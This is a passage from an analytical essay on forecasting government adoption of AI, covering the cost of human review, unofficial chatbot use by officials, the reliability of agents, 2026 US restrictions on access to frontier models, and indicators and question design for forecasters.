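Cheaper models speed up adoption most when the model is a large part of the cost. Suppose an agency pays $10 to decide a claim with AI's help: $1 for the model, $6 for the official who checks the result and $3 for a share of installing and securing the system. If the model's price falls by 90%, the total falls only to $9.10. If the agency then stops checking, it falls to $3.10. Cheaper models therefore do little to speed up the adoption of tools that advise officials, but they raise the official's share of the cost, which makes the check more tempting to cut.

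Advertised prices can also leave out much of the human work. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in model fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many attempts it took to write. An agency that wants an agent to apply its benefit rules would likewise have to write those rules down precisely, which many offices have never done.

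Unofficial use is a bigger departure from the past. A clerk in 1930 could not adopt a civil service examination on his own, but any official with a phone can now ask a chatbot what to do with a case. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors, so neither figure can serve as a baseline for officials. The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that doctors who consult AI have not handed their patients' care over to it.

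Unofficial use could give AI an important role in government that no record shows. In April 2025 several news outlets suggested that the White House had used a chatbot to set its tariffs, because the rates matched a formula that popular models recommended. The government denied it. An official can start relying heavily on an AI system in a single afternoon, without a purchase, a pilot or an inventory entry. Capacity and mandates would have little influence on this kind of adoption, which should depend on individual officials' habits and how much time they have for each decision.

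Agents could also weaken the link between capacity and adoption. A conventional system needs a connection to an agency's databases, but an agent may be able to work through the same screens as a clerk. If so, a small town could automate a task without replacing its old software. But Vaintrob expects agents to be especially hard for governments to deploy in the short run, since an agent with a clerk's access can also make a clerk's mistakes thousands of times. The joint statement's signatories thought AI might still not be dependable enough in 2029 for settings that require very high assurance. An agent that handles 99% of 10,000 claims correctly each month still gets 100 wrong, and the agency has to find them. Agencies will probably adopt agents sooner for tasks a person can check in seconds, such as a change of address, than for tasks that take as long to check as to do.

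Earlier studies of adoption assume that any government can buy the technology, but that has not been a safe assumption for the strongest AI models since restrictions on access began in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" for reviewing and sharing the most advanced models. According to Just Security, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have imposed without statutory authority. On June 12, the Commerce Department nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it caused the public to lose access altogether until the models returned on July 1.

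OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that opposes the administration, argues that companies now treat a voluntary process as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The government finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

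So far the delays have been short. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 19 days, and about 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and the reported approval of a wider one. A town that takes two years to buy software would hardly notice either delay. The threat of another withdrawal could affect adoption more than the delays themselves. If a ministry in Rome used an American model to process pensions and lost it overnight because its staff are foreigners, it might refuse to depend on any American model, even if it got the model back within three weeks. Or it might switch to a weaker open model that it can run on its own computers and that nobody can withdraw.

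Access limits could therefore slow adoption of the strongest models abroad while encouraging adoption of weaker ones. Within the United States, they may widen the gap between security agencies, which are likely to get new models early, and everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan make a related criticism, that release restrictions limit people who would use a model for good as well as those who would misuse it.

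### What a forecaster should watch

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that public institutions should not plan around a single forecast of AI progress and should decide in advance which developments will trigger stricter controls. The paper offers no new data, but forecasters can apply the same approach by deciding now what evidence would change their minds.

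| Indicator | What it would show |
|---|---|
| High-impact uses in full service at each agency, under an unchanged definition | Whether agencies are really delegating more or only relabeling tools |
| What each agency pays for AI by usage, from October 2026 | Whether wide access has become routine use |
| Cases per official per day where AI recommends the outcome | Whether officials still decide or mostly approve |
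| New AI uses at the agencies that lost the most staff | Whether need outweighs the loss of capacity |
| Purchases for immigration, policing and benefits after a change of party | Whether ideology decides what governments use AI for |
| The gap between large and small governments in using agents | Whether agents lower the capacity barrier |
| Emergency waivers of testing or purchasing rules | Whether a rushed adoption has begun |
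| Days between a model's release and foreign governments' access to it | Whether supply now limits adoption |

The number of cases per official is probably the most informative of these for consequential roles, and the hardest to obtain. Agencies rarely publish it, but auditors and courts can demand it. It would also capture unofficial use of AI, since an office that suddenly doubles its output with the same staff and official software is probably using unofficial tools.

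Waivers are useful because they appear before the adoption they allow. The other indicators mostly lag, the US inventory by several months, so a forecaster who relies on the inventory alone could miss the start of a rush. But a waiver may reflect routine impatience with a slow rule, and one or two a year would mean little.

Forecasters also need questions with clear answers. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes rules for how it will judge each question, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters in a similar way. "Will the US government use AI for consequential decisions by 2028?" is a poor question, because a lenient judge could say yes today and a strict one could say no indefinitely. "How many high-impact uses will the Social Security Administration list as operating in its 2027 inventory?" has a clear answer, though the agency could change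 it by relabeling uses. Forecasters could instead ask whether, by the end of 2028, an inspector general or a court will find that a federal agency denied benefits without any official reading the file. That answer would be harder to manipulate, but the question would miss cases that nobody investigates.

By asking conditional questions, forecasters can estimate the chance of an order separately from its effect. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a president will order agencies to use agents for benefit claims within two years. The forecaster also sees an 80% chance that a given agency will do so if ordered, and a 10% chance if not. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. If the order comes, the forecaster should move straight to 80%, whereas someone who had only extrapolated from past growth would need another year of data to notice the change.
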